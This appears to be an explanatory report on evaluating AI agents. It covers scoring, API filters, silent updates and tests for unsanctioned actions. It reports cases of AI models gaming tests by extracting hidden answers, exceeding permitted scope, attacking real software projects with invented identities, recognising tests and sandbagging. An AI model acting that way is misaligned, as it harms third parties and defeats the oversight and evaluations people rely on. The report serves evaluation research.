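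Reading a sample of transcripts helps, but CAISI warns that spot checks can miss rare behaviour. If an agent cheats in 1% of runs, someone who reads 50 transcripts has a 61% chance of seeing no cheating. An evaluator with little time should read the passes first, since only they can contain false successes. Another model can search the remaining transcripts. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* describes a free tool for this.

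### One model, three time horizons

Evaluators also have to decide how to score the cheating they find. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than with any other public model it had run in the same scaffold. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. METR calculated the model's 50% time horizon in three ways.

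| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | What this assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) | The model couldn't have done the tasks honestly |
| Discard | About 71 hours (13 to 11,400) | The remaining runs are representative |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | The shortcut shows the same ability as the intended solution |

METR considers none of these estimates robust. Its standard method counts cheating as failure, which avoids crediting shortcuts but may understate what the model could do without cheating. Counting cheating as success can overstate the model's ability, since finding an answer key doesn't show that it could have written the program. Discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that were most informative about the horizon.

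METR believed that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. These are reasonable grounds, though the trend wouldn't be a good way to detect a sudden jump. Rerunning the tasks with the loopholes closed and the rules stated more clearly could provide more direct evidence. METR thinks the wording of the prompt and the task instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

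Cheating may still be evidence of a different capability. A model that extracts hidden source code from a test environment has shown some skill at getting around technical restrictions, and an evaluator of autonomous action should record that skill separately.

### When a model solves nearly all the longest tasks

If an agent completes nearly all the longest tasks, we can rule out a low horizon but can't tell much about how high it is. With the slope calculated earlier for Claude Opus 4.5, an agent would complete all five of the longest tasks in a suite 32% of the time if its horizon were ten times their length, and 73% of the time if it were a hundred times their length. Five successes are therefore quite compatible with either horizon.

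METR estimated a horizon of 162 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an older OpenAI model, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes. The top of that interval was about five times the bottom, compared with about 13 times for Claude Opus 4.6. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could have changed an estimate of 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6 to something like eight or 20 hours.

METR has since added longer tasks, but timing people on them is expensive. METR pays its programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and many programmers would have to leave their jobs to do it.

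Failures are also harder to interpret when a model scores near the ceiling. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, a METR researcher, describes a "noise ceiling", a score that models can't reasonably be expected to exceed because some tasks contain errors. If 3% of tasks are broken and a model fails 4%, most of its failures may be unrelated to its ability. Its score then supports a lower bound on its time horizon, such as "at least 16 hours", and the evaluator can still learn from how consistently the model succeeds and how many tokens it uses.

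### A form for reporting results

A short report can contain all the information that a reader needs to interpret the score. This one uses invented results for the dead web server:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version name in the API, the reasoning setting and the dates of the runs |
| Scaffold | A plain loop with a terminal, no web access and no hints about log files; code published |
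| Budget | 10 million tokens per run, input and output combined; no successes after 4 million |
| Runs | 32 planned, 30 scored, 27 successful; all transcripts read; two failures from a wrong diagnosis and one from stopping too early |
| Exclusions | Two runs in which the sandbox crashed before the model received the task |
| Claim supported | With this scaffold and budget, the model repairs this fault in about 90% of runs (95% confidence interval 73% to 98%) |

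The exclusions line should let readers recalculate the score. *From Evidence to Action* (2026), a study of how agents fail, reports that 2,062 of 2,073 planned runs in one set of experiments were scored and the other 11 were lost to technical faults. One of its comparisons counts unscored runs as failures. Doing the same in the web server example would lower the success rate from 90% to 84%.

If the agent had failed in all 30 scored runs, the results would support the claim that its success rate on this fault, with this scaffold and budget, is probably below 9.5%. They would not support changing the last line to "the model cannot repair web servers".

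## What the public API leaves out

An evaluator who uses the public API is testing a commercial product, even though the test report names a model version. Filters, hidden reasoning, serving software and usage limits come between the model and the customer, and a provider can change most of them without changing the model's name. The developer's own staff may also be using a newer model, with tools and credentials that no customer gets. An outsider can measure only some of these differences.

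### Refusals and filters

Refusal training changes a model's weights so that it declines certain requests. A safety classifier is a separate filter that reads requests or replies and blocks some of them. Either can make a run fail even when the model could do the task. Charnock and colleagues warn that, for this reason, people who test only the commercial version can't reliably find the limits of a model's abilities.

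According to OpenAI's September report on its research, the company had preliminary evidence in August 2026 that GPT-6 Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, and it moved the model into more secure environments. The version it then released publicly refuses advanced cyber requests, but a small group of testers is allowed to use the model's full capabilities. A member of the public who tested Astra on hacking tasks could therefore record a very low score, even though OpenAI thought the model might be dangerous at those tasks.

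Filters that block suspected attacks are likely to interrupt infrastructure work, because much of it resembles an attack. Administrators and intruders both scan networks to find machines, read files that contain passwords and create accounts with scripts. Even a filter that makes few mistakes can ruin long runs. If it wrongly blocks 1% of calls at random and any block ends the run, only 37% of 100-call runs will finish (0.99¹⁰⁰). The evaluator might wrongly conclude that the agent loses track of what it is doing on long jobs.

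Open refusals and blocks are easy to count, but they don't show what the model could have done. To find out, an evaluator can write two versions of a task that need the same technical steps, such as restoring an owner's access to a machine after a lost password and breaking into that machine. If the agent succeeds at the first and refuses the second, it probably has the skill. If it fails at both, the evaluator still can't tell. This method works poorly for the most dangerous tasks, which may have no harmless version, and it won't detect a model that makes a weak attempt instead of refusing.

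These errors mostly make the model look less capable than it is. A success despite the filters still counts, so the filtered score is a lower bound on the model's ability. It is also the right measure of what an ordinary customer can do with the product, at least until customers find a way around the filters.

### Hidden reasoning

Suppose an agent reads the error log of the dead web server, then stops and briefly reports that it could not fix the problem. It may have misunderstood the log, or it may have found the solution but decided that it had no permission to delete files. Charnock and colleagues argue that access to the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, helps evaluators tell refusals and apparent underperformance from a real limit on the model's ability.

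Through a public API, the evaluator may get only a summary of that reasoning, or only its token count. A summary can easily include the diagnosis but omit the sentence in which the model decided not to act on it. The token count shows how much work the model did before stopping, but a high or low count is compatible with either explanation.

An experiment can partly make up for the missing reasoning. The evaluator can rerun the task and tell the agent explicitly that it may delete old logs. If the agent now repairs the server in most runs, lack of permission was probably the obstacle. But each experiment tests only one guess, while the full reasoning might suggest an explanation the evaluator hadn't thought of. Even the full reasoning can leave things out. When AISI caught models cheating, the models' written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating.

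### Changes behind the same name

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines what nine companies that sell access to their own models disclose about later changes. It defines a silent update as a change that materially affects how the system behaves but has no public notice linking it to a version and date. A new system prompt, a stricter classifier or a different rule for routing requests can qualify, even if the weights stay the same.

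All nine companies offered dated or otherwise versioned model names. Only five documented names that let customers keep calling the same snapshot, and only two published a central list showing which snapshot each general name currently referred to. DeepSeek, for example, has used the name "deepseek-chat" for several models since May 2024. An evaluator should therefore call a dated snapshot whenever one exists. Even then, none of the nine published enough information for an outsider to confirm that the model behind the API was the one in the company's safety evaluations. One person did the scoring, mostly from public documents, so the results measure disclosure, not how often companies change models silently.

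Changes can also be accidental. In August and early September 2025, three infrastructure bugs intermittently made Claude's answers worse. The first complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that the faults included routing errors that affected up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, with no change to the API.

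Agents are more exposed to such faults than chatbots are. If a fault randomly affects 5% of calls, a single question has a 5% chance of encountering it, while a 100-call run has a 99.4% chance of encountering it at least once. The agent may recover, as it might from its own mistakes, but the result then reflects both the model's ability and the fault.

Someone who tests only the finished product can make the opposite mistake and blame the model for a problem in the software around it. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that three overlapping changes to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, caused weeks of complaints that spring. The changes did not affect the API or the model's weights.

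### Testing which model answers

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) treated the identity of a model as a statistical question. The auditor sends the same prompts to the API and to a trusted copy of the model, and collects about ten replies per prompt from each. To compare two replies, the auditor counts the positions at which they have the same character. The distance between the two sources is then:

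distance = S(trusted, trusted) + S(API, API) − 2 × S(trusted, API)

Here S is the average similarity between pairs of replies to the same prompt. If both sources run the same model in the same way, replies from different sources should be about as similar as replies from the same source, so the terms roughly cancel. The auditor can estimate how large a distance chance could produce by shuffling the replies between the two groups many times and recalculating the distance each time. If the original distance is larger than nearly all of the shuffled ones, the two sources probably differ.

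In simulations, this test detected altered models (for example, ones compressed to run more cheaply) in a median of 77.4% of trials. Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial services that ran four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. Some were further from the original than a different model would have been. The test doesn't show why they differed, or whether the altered versions were worse at any particular task.

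Anyone can download Llama, so an auditor can compare an API's replies with those of a trusted copy. No outsider has a trusted copy of Claude or GPT-6 Astra, so an auditor can only compare today's replies with earlier ones from the same API. This can reveal a change, but it can't show that the API served the advertised model to begin with.

Later methods made it cheap to watch for changes. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent services the single letter "x", asked for one token back, and recorded the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens. They checked 189 services every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes at 29 of them. At GPT-4.1's prices, a year of hourly checks costs about $0.14 per service, compared with $146 for the method by Gao and colleagues. However, only 23% of the services they could reach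 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, returned these probabilities. The method also can't distinguish a new model from new hardware. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a method that needs only the output tokens and reports running it on 131 services.

A provider that replaces the model for only some requests is harder to catch. Honest providers choose different settings, which also change the replies, and an auditor has to allow for that. *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, reports that the test by Gao and colleagues, adapted to allow for these differences, never detected a cheaper model that answered 10% of 200 requests. The company's own method looks for individual replies that would be very surprising from the claimed model. It caught the same level of substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test cases, but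 almost never in one where the substitute was the previous release of the same model. The method also requires the claimed model's weights. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) points out that a dishonest provider might recognise an auditor's unusual queries and send those to the genuine model.

The clearest evidence of possible model substitution comes from unofficial resellers, which attract researchers who find the official APIs too expensive or can't buy access in their country. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 17 such services in 187 research papers. Of 24 model endpoints tested from three of the resellers, 11 failed identity checks. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of a set of medical questions correctly through Google's API, but about 37% through the resellers. A reseller that passes a check may still change the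 model the next day.

Evaluators who buy access directly from a large developer probably have less reason to worry about deliberate model substitution than about an undisclosed change to a filter or routing rule. They can check for either by running the same small set of tasks before, during and after the main test. A large drop in scores would be a reason to stop and investigate, although a set of twenty tasks would miss most small changes.

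### Rate limits and terms of use

A rate limit caps how many requests or tokens a customer can use in a given time. Charnock and colleagues note that it may keep evaluators from collecting enough runs for statistically significant results. Bringing the upper bound on a success rate below 1% would take 299 runs, all of them failures, or about three billion tokens at 10 million per run. A customer limited to a million tokens a minute would need about 50 hours, but one limited to 100,000 would need about three weeks, and the provider might well change something in that time. A scaffold that doesn't retry rejected calls could also record them as failures by the model.

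Some tests may break the provider's rules. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies had terms that either restrict benchmarking explicitly or forbid certain competitive uses in ways that may discourage outside evaluation. They propose legal protection for benchmarking in the public interest. Without it, some evaluators may avoid the tests most likely to annoy a provider, and readers of the published results can't tell which tests they skipped.

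### Models that outsiders can't call

Developers use models before releasing them, and some are never released. OpenAI was running experiments with Astra-class models in July 2026, but outsiders could not test Astra through an ordinary account until September. In a poll at the company, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to help from a mid-career engineer equipped with a 2024 model, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). The poll reflects only the opinion of a few employees, but an outsider testing older public models could neither confirm nor dispute it.

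If time horizons double every four months, an internal model two months ahead of the public one would have a horizon about 1.4 times as long, and one six months ahead about 2.8 times. These figures assume that the internal model follows the public trend, which an outsider can't check. Peter Wildeford, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the acceleration in AI progress is visible only when internal models are included. METR carried out an assessment from inside Anthropic in 2026, but the public version omits some of its most important findings.

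### What the developer gives its agents

The same model can also do more inside the company because staff give it more resources. In October, OpenAI's agents worked the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day, the Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). By mid-October, more than two-thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over 10% were running at least 16. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day at API prices, and the heaviest-using tenth each used about $23,000 or more.

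An outsider with enough money can also run 16 agents. It is much harder to match the access OpenAI's agents have, which includes the company's private code, computing clusters and credentials for launching a training run. OpenAI publishes how much its researchers use agents, but outsiders can't learn from the API which systems each agent can open or which actions need a person's approval.

These affordances can also change quickly without any change to a model's weights or its scores on tests run through a public API. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that ran the isolated environments used in training, then restored it with many more restrictions. In the week after OpenAI restricted Astra in August, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the workloads it analysed fell by 59%, while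 increased use of other models offset most of the drop.

### Success on real work

OpenAI's November report on its research tasks gives outsiders a rare look at agents with such internal access. The agents' success rate on tasks of two to four hours doubled between March and October. The rate varied even more by kind of work. Agents succeeded on 72% of technical questions but only 29% of tasks that involved building environments for training and testing models. For the broader category of building research infrastructure, the rate from August to October was 43%, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

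OpenAI acknowledges that some of the rise since March may come from changes in what researchers delegate. The effect could be large. Suppose agents do only two tasks, and their success rates stay at the levels OpenAI reports: 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves finished models. If monitoring grows from a quarter of the work to three-quarters, the average success rate rises from 38.5% to 65.5%, even though the agents haven't improved at either task.

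Reported success rates also depend on how success is defined. For its September report, OpenAI used an AI agent to classify outcomes and left out the uncertain cases. In a hypothetical set of 100 tasks with 37 successes, 43 failures and 20 uncertain cases, the reported rate would be 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 37% to 57%. People also intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the September data. Many of those tasks might count as failures in a sandbox test without a human helper. For assessing misuse, they are closer to successes, because a malicious user can intervene too.

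Naam takes company data of this kind as evidence that benchmarks greatly overstate autonomy, and he claims that the gap is widening. He calculates that from June to October, the length of task that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than either an extrapolation of METR's chart or *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast of very rapid progress, would predict. If he is right, an evaluator who trusts benchmark trends will overestimate real autonomy by more each month.

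But the two kinds of data measure different things. Lee explained in April that the goal of a task at work can change halfway through, and that colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good. When an agent fails to satisfy a researcher, the agent may have lacked the skill, or the request may have been vague. Naam adjusts for this, but no outsider can check how well the adjustment works. Researchers may also give agents harder two-hour tasks as the agents improve, which would hold down the measured success rate while ability rises. This could explain some of the widening gap, though nobody has shown how much.

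Naam's evidence is more persuasive about how long a company can let an agent work unsupervised than about the most a model can do on a clearly defined task with a good scaffold.

Better information from the developer could raise some of the evaluator's estimates and lower others, even for the same model. If the developer's logs showed that a classifier had ended most of the failed runs, the evaluator should raise the estimate of the model's ability. If records of similar repairs inside the company showed that staff had to step in half the time, the evaluator should lower the estimate of how well the agent works alone.

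## Testing whether a model acts unasked

A language model does nothing until a program calls it, so it can't start a job by itself. But once somebody has started an agent's loop, each reply determines what the software does next, and the person who made the request may not be watching. If the request is "Get the website working", the model has to choose the subgoals and the means, including what to do with the log files, and nothing in the loop limits it to choices the person would have approved.

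Because API calls are stateless, an unrequested aim can persist between calls only if it is in the transcript, the agent's notes or its saved files, or if the weights produce it again each time. An evaluator can search the notes and files. The transcript is less conclusive when the provider hides the model's reasoning, and a tendency in the weights may appear only in particular situations.

### Means, scope and aims

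Suppose a company asks an agent only to get its website working again. The agent might do any of these things:

- Delete old logs and restart the server. Nobody mentioned these steps, but the request implies them. The agent is choosing the means to a goal that somebody gave it.
- Use an administrator's password, which it came across in a file, to take disk space from another machine. This serves the company's goal but goes beyond the scope of what the company permitted.
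- Rent a second machine and store a copy of its own scaffold there. This does nothing for the website, so the agent is pursuing an aim nobody set.

Borrowing the password and renting the machine are self-directed actions. Deleting the logs is self-directed only if the company had said to leave them alone. Whether a command is ordinary diligence or a breach depends on the model's instructions, so evaluators have to state the permitted scope before they can count breaches.

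Agents can also overstep by mistake. OpenAI (2026) describes a test in which Irregular, a security company, told models that they had no internet access, although a faulty set-up had left it on. The fictional target shared its name with a real website, and a model broke into the real one. Anthropic found four incidents in which Claude had received a similar false assurance. These cases are poor evidence that a model disregards limits, because the testers had misinformed it about them.

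In the best-documented cases of 2026, models exceeded their permitted scope to complete a task that somebody had set. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior". Mallen told NPR that there is now fairly strong evidence that current systems are not gaming their tasks to serve a very long-term goal. That is reassuring about their aims, but an agent can still attack someone's machine in order to finish its task.

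### Designing a test

An evaluator can look for aims nobody set by giving an agent a working machine, a terminal and little or no instruction, and letting it run. Nothing the agent then does is meant to finish an assigned task. The results are still hard to interpret. Many scaffolds respond to a reply without a tool call by sending an automatic message to carry on, so the model may act only because it keeps being told to continue. And if the agent does nothing remarkable in 30 runs, it could still do so in nearly 10% of runs, a limit that applies only to this one unusual situation.

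The evaluator can also set a task that is very hard to complete within the rules and leave open a forbidden route that would make it easier. On the web server, the disk might be full of files that the agent must not delete, and a nearby configuration file might contain a cloud password that it must not use. If the agent stays within the rules, the evaluator has to check that it noticed the password, because a run in which it missed the password is evidence of poor searching rather than restraint.

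An evaluator can also let agents work for a long time on a real network. This avoids the inaccuracies of a simulation but puts strangers at risk. AISI unintentionally ran such a test in July 2026.

### What happened in AISI's July runs

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a comparison of two of its simulated network ranges, in which seven models made 122 attempts. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and it ran the models without the developers' cyber classifiers. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, and invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, and no agent broke out of its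 sandbox.

The pooled rate is 8.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4.5% to 14.4%, but it mixes models that behaved very differently. Of the 19 actions, 17 came from Mythos 5 and the other two from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol, which gives these rates:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% (11% to 35%) |
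| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% (0.5% to 15%) |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% (0% to 8%) |

The pooled rate would have been higher with more runs of Mythos 5 and fewer of the others, even with no change in any model. The intervals are also too narrow because they assume independent runs, whereas one agent left accounts and instructions in public that later agents found and used. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another developer's agent had left behind.

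The instructions were also unclear. They listed the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, but didn't cover how the agents were allowed to use the internet. In some runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the intended scope. Agents also overstepped in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly, so these flaws don't explain every case. Still, 21% is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would overstep on a well-specified job.

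The runs are much better evidence that such behaviour is possible at all. According to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, none of the models AISI had tested by December 2025 showed harmful or spontaneous behaviour. Seven months later, an agent tried to deceive a real person although nobody had told it to.

### A simulation made to provoke overstepping

After the July runs, AISI built a safer test of the same behaviour. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, which placed agents in simulated hacking exercises. A supply-chain attack plants harmful code in software that the real target uses. Here, that software belonged to people outside the exercise.

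A model wrote 100 scenarios, using guidance on what was likely to bring out the behaviour. Most began with a summary of earlier work in which every attempt had failed, and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Another model, usually Claude Opus 5, simulated the terminal by making up the result of each command. The researchers ran each scenario five times, with up to 200 turns per run.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the pre-release version of Astra, with its cyber classifiers off, carried out an attack in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on fewer scenarios, never did. Some runs used up their budget partway through an attack, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

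These percentages don't estimate how often Astra oversteps in ordinary work, because the scenarios were meant to provoke overstepping. Souly and colleagues also singled out ten scenarios in which Astra had overstepped most often in early testing, but that selection can't account for much of the difference from Sol. Even if Astra had attacked in every run of those ten, its overall rate of 29.2% would still require attacks in about 21% of the other runs.

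On the ten chosen scenarios, Astra carried out the attack in 26 of 50 runs with the standard instructions, but in only 4 of 49 when Souly and colleagues added "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope". Most of the attacks therefore seem to have relied on a loose reading of what the instructions allowed. The attacks that still occurred (8% of runs, with an interval from about 3% to 19%) are more worrying, because the added sentence ruled out that reading.

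The scaffold also affected the result. In 82% of runs on the ten scenarios, Astra asked the operator at least once for permission to take a specific action. The two older models never asked. No operator was present, so the scaffold always replied, "Please proceed to the next step using your best judgement". Astra treated this as permission in 44% of runs, sometimes after noting in its reasoning that the message was probably automatic. An evaluator could easily change the message to "No one is available, so don't assume permission" and measure how much overstepping remains.

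### Different reasons for the same zero

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on this test and read their full reasoning to see why the models sometimes held back.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
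| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it met or expected obstacles. It might well have gone further in an easier scenario, or with more skill. The reasons for stopping are only indicative, because many transcripts contained more than one. An outsider who sees only the actions would have even less evidence of why a model stopped.

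OpenAI reached a more favourable view of Astra from a different simulation, which used more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's programming work. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, monitors raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. In one flagged run, Astra used a service's credential to read Slack messages. Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials, though less often overall.

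Based on its simulation, OpenAI describes Astra as better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope, while AISI found it worse. They could both be right, because OpenAI tested ordinary work, while AISI gave its agents a hacking exercise and a long record of failure. A company using an agent for routine repairs should probably give more weight to OpenAI's results, and one planning to leave an agent on a nearly impossible job for days should give more weight to AISI's.

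It is unclear how far any of this applies outside hacking exercises. Järviniemi and colleagues offer no evidence about other settings, and an exercise that asks for one kind of attack may make another seem more acceptable. However, The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* quotes Anthropic's view that the underlying failures are not necessarily specific to cyber incidents.

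### Replaying the decision

Researchers can turn a run that went wrong into a test. Järviniemi and colleagues restarted Mythos 5 from the point in the July attack's transcript just before it submitted the malicious code, this time with simulated tools. They edited the summary of its earlier work to include evidence that the maintainer was a real person uninvolved in the exercise. In separate calls, they asked the model whether going ahead would cause harm.

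After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But when the researchers let it continue the task, it attacked in every sample, even with 16 edits. When they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models tested often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. When the models were asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear only for Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5. An evaluator who relied on the answers would have been badly misled about Mythos 5 in particular.

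Mythos 5's reasoning gives some idea of why. It often concluded, without good grounds, that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated and that the attack was therefore acceptable. They call this "motivated reasoning", probably in favour of finishing the task, but admit that their evidence for its cause is indirect.

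According to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of Anthropic's own replays from one point in the transcript, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%. These figures are the chance of attacking once a run has reached that point. To estimate how often a fresh run would end in an attack, an evaluator would have to multiply that chance by the chance of reaching the point, then add the chance of attacks that begin in other ways.

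### The access behind these results

None of these tests was possible with an ordinary API key alone.

| Test | Additional access |
|---|---|
| AISI's July runs | Cyber classifiers off; models in configurations not on general sale |
| AISI's September simulation | Astra before its release, cyber classifiers off, full reasoning |
| AISI's replays of the July attack | Unredacted transcripts, cyber classifiers off, full reasoning |
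| OpenAI's simulation | The company's own records of internal tasks |

Someone with an API key can still build a version of the September test, since the simulated machines are only text from another model. They can write the history of failures, place a tempting password in a file, and change the sentence that defines the scope. But the provider's filters may end the run before the agent does anything forbidden. A block is weak evidence that the agent attempted something forbidden, because the filters also stop legitimate administrative work. If the agent holds back, the evaluator may not learn whether it respected the rules or saw no way to break them.

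### From one agent to a thousand

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, disclosed that autonomous agents had broken into its systems. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI later confirmed that the agents came from one of its internal cybersecurity evaluations. In an investigation published in August, METR counted about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation but had exchanged tens of thousands of messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack. METR thought they did so mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, so they too seem to have exceeded their scope in order to complete a task.

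Tests of single agents might not have predicted the incident. Suppose that one agent working alone would start something similar in 0.1% of runs. An evaluator who tested it 30 times would have a 97% chance of seeing no incident (0.999³⁰), but with 1,200 independent agents, the chance that at least one starts an incident is about 70%. The evaluator would need about 3,000 runs without an incident to bring the upper bound on the rate down to 0.1%.

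That calculation covers only the start. At a rate of 0.1%, about one of 1,200 independent agents would overstep, but 700 did. Each agent may have been very likely to overstep in that environment, in which case a few single runs there would have revealed the problem. Or some agents may have found the route and others followed, and then no number of isolated runs would have shown how far the behavior could spread. The messages make the second explanation plausible, but on their own they don't show how much of the attack it accounts for. In AISI's July runs, agents also used what earlier ones had left for them, though on a smaller scale.

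An evaluator could test for spread by running twenty agents in a sandbox with a shared folder. In half the trials, the folder would contain a note, supposedly from a colleague, recommending a forbidden shortcut. Comparing how many agents take the shortcut with and without the note would measure its influence. The results are bound to be noisy. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that moving from a model to a system and then to many agents adds many more sources of variation.

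Working for days also changes the behaviour of a single agent. The further Mythos 5 got with its task, the more often it wrote that the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence for this hadn't become stronger. A short test that starts from a clean transcript would miss this change. Starting from a summary of failed work, as AISI does, quickly imitates a long run. But the tester decides what is in the summary, so it contains only the kinds of history the tester has thought of.

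### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, complicates the results because it can have opposite effects. A model may overstep more if it concludes that the machines are simulated, since nobody real would suffer, or less if it concludes that someone is checking its conduct. AISI measures these effects separately.

Järviniemi and colleagues found that in 89% of runs, Astra wrote in its reasoning that the tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for each of the others. Astra's 32% could therefore be higher than its rate on a real network. Earlier versions of the simulation had been recognizably fake, so Souly and colleagues had already improved it, for instance by letting the model that ran it go back and correct its mistakes. Astra found real errors in the simulation, but it also invented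 some. It once claimed that a string of characters was synthetic because it was one character too short, but the length was correct.

The possibility of a test of conduct came up in Mythos 5's reasoning in only 2% of runs. When the researchers asked afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers identified it at least partly as a test of alignment, meaning whether the model acts as its developers and users intend. The second figure is much higher because the question itself prompts the model to consider the exercise's purpose. Neither figure directly shows what affected the model's actions, but an outsider without access to the reasoning can only ask the model.

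Newer Anthropic models recognised the purpose of the test much more often and overstepped much less. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether the models had become better behaved or better at spotting tests. They think test awareness may partly explain Claude Opus 5.5's clean record, because the model generally didn't attack when it suspected that its conduct was being tested.

A model might overstep in 10% of real jobs but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises none of the evaluator's tests, the chance of 30 clean runs is about 4% (0.9³⁰), so a clean record is good evidence that the evaluator is not testing such a model. If it recognises 90% of the tests, it oversteps in only 1% of test runs, and the chance of a clean record rises to 74%. A model that never oversteps would always have a clean record, so the result does little to help the evaluator tell the two models apart.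 More runs of the same recognisable test would help slowly, and not at all if the model recognised the test every time.

Hiding a test from a model is difficult. In an experiment listed among AISI's updates for April 2026, researchers took some precautions and then put an agent in a sandbox on their research platform. The agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the human operators was, and worked out a timeline of some of AISI's research. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, said in a statement quoted by NPR that evaluators are losing the ability to test models when the models believe nobody is watching.

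### Failing on purpose

A model that recognises a test of ability could also perform below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. In the capability results, the upper bound of 9.5% after 30 failures therefore applies to how often the agent succeeds when it behaves as it did in the test, and applies to its ability only if it was trying to succeed.

Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes tests in which researchers instructed Astra to evade monitoring, and it could underperform on evaluations without being detected. OpenAI stresses that the tests were deliberately adversarial. They show that Astra can underperform when instructed, but leave open whether it has ever done so without an instruction. Mallen's view that current systems don't pursue goals beyond their task is some reason to doubt that it has, since a model would need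 a motive to hide its ability. But the task itself could give it a motive, for example if the instructions mention that a high score will lead to restrictions.

Evaluators can look for odd patterns, such as an agent that fails easy tasks but passes harder ones of the same kind, or one whose score drops when the prompt mentions a safety test. These checks could catch clumsy underperformance, but a model that chose its failures consistently would pass them. In December 2025, AISI published the results of an exercise that compared ten detection methods. An evaluator with access to a model's internals might add some version of these methods.

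If an agent repairs the web server without cheating, it has shown that it can. The evaluator doesn't need to know whether it was holding back, because failing on purpose can only make an agent look less capable than it is.

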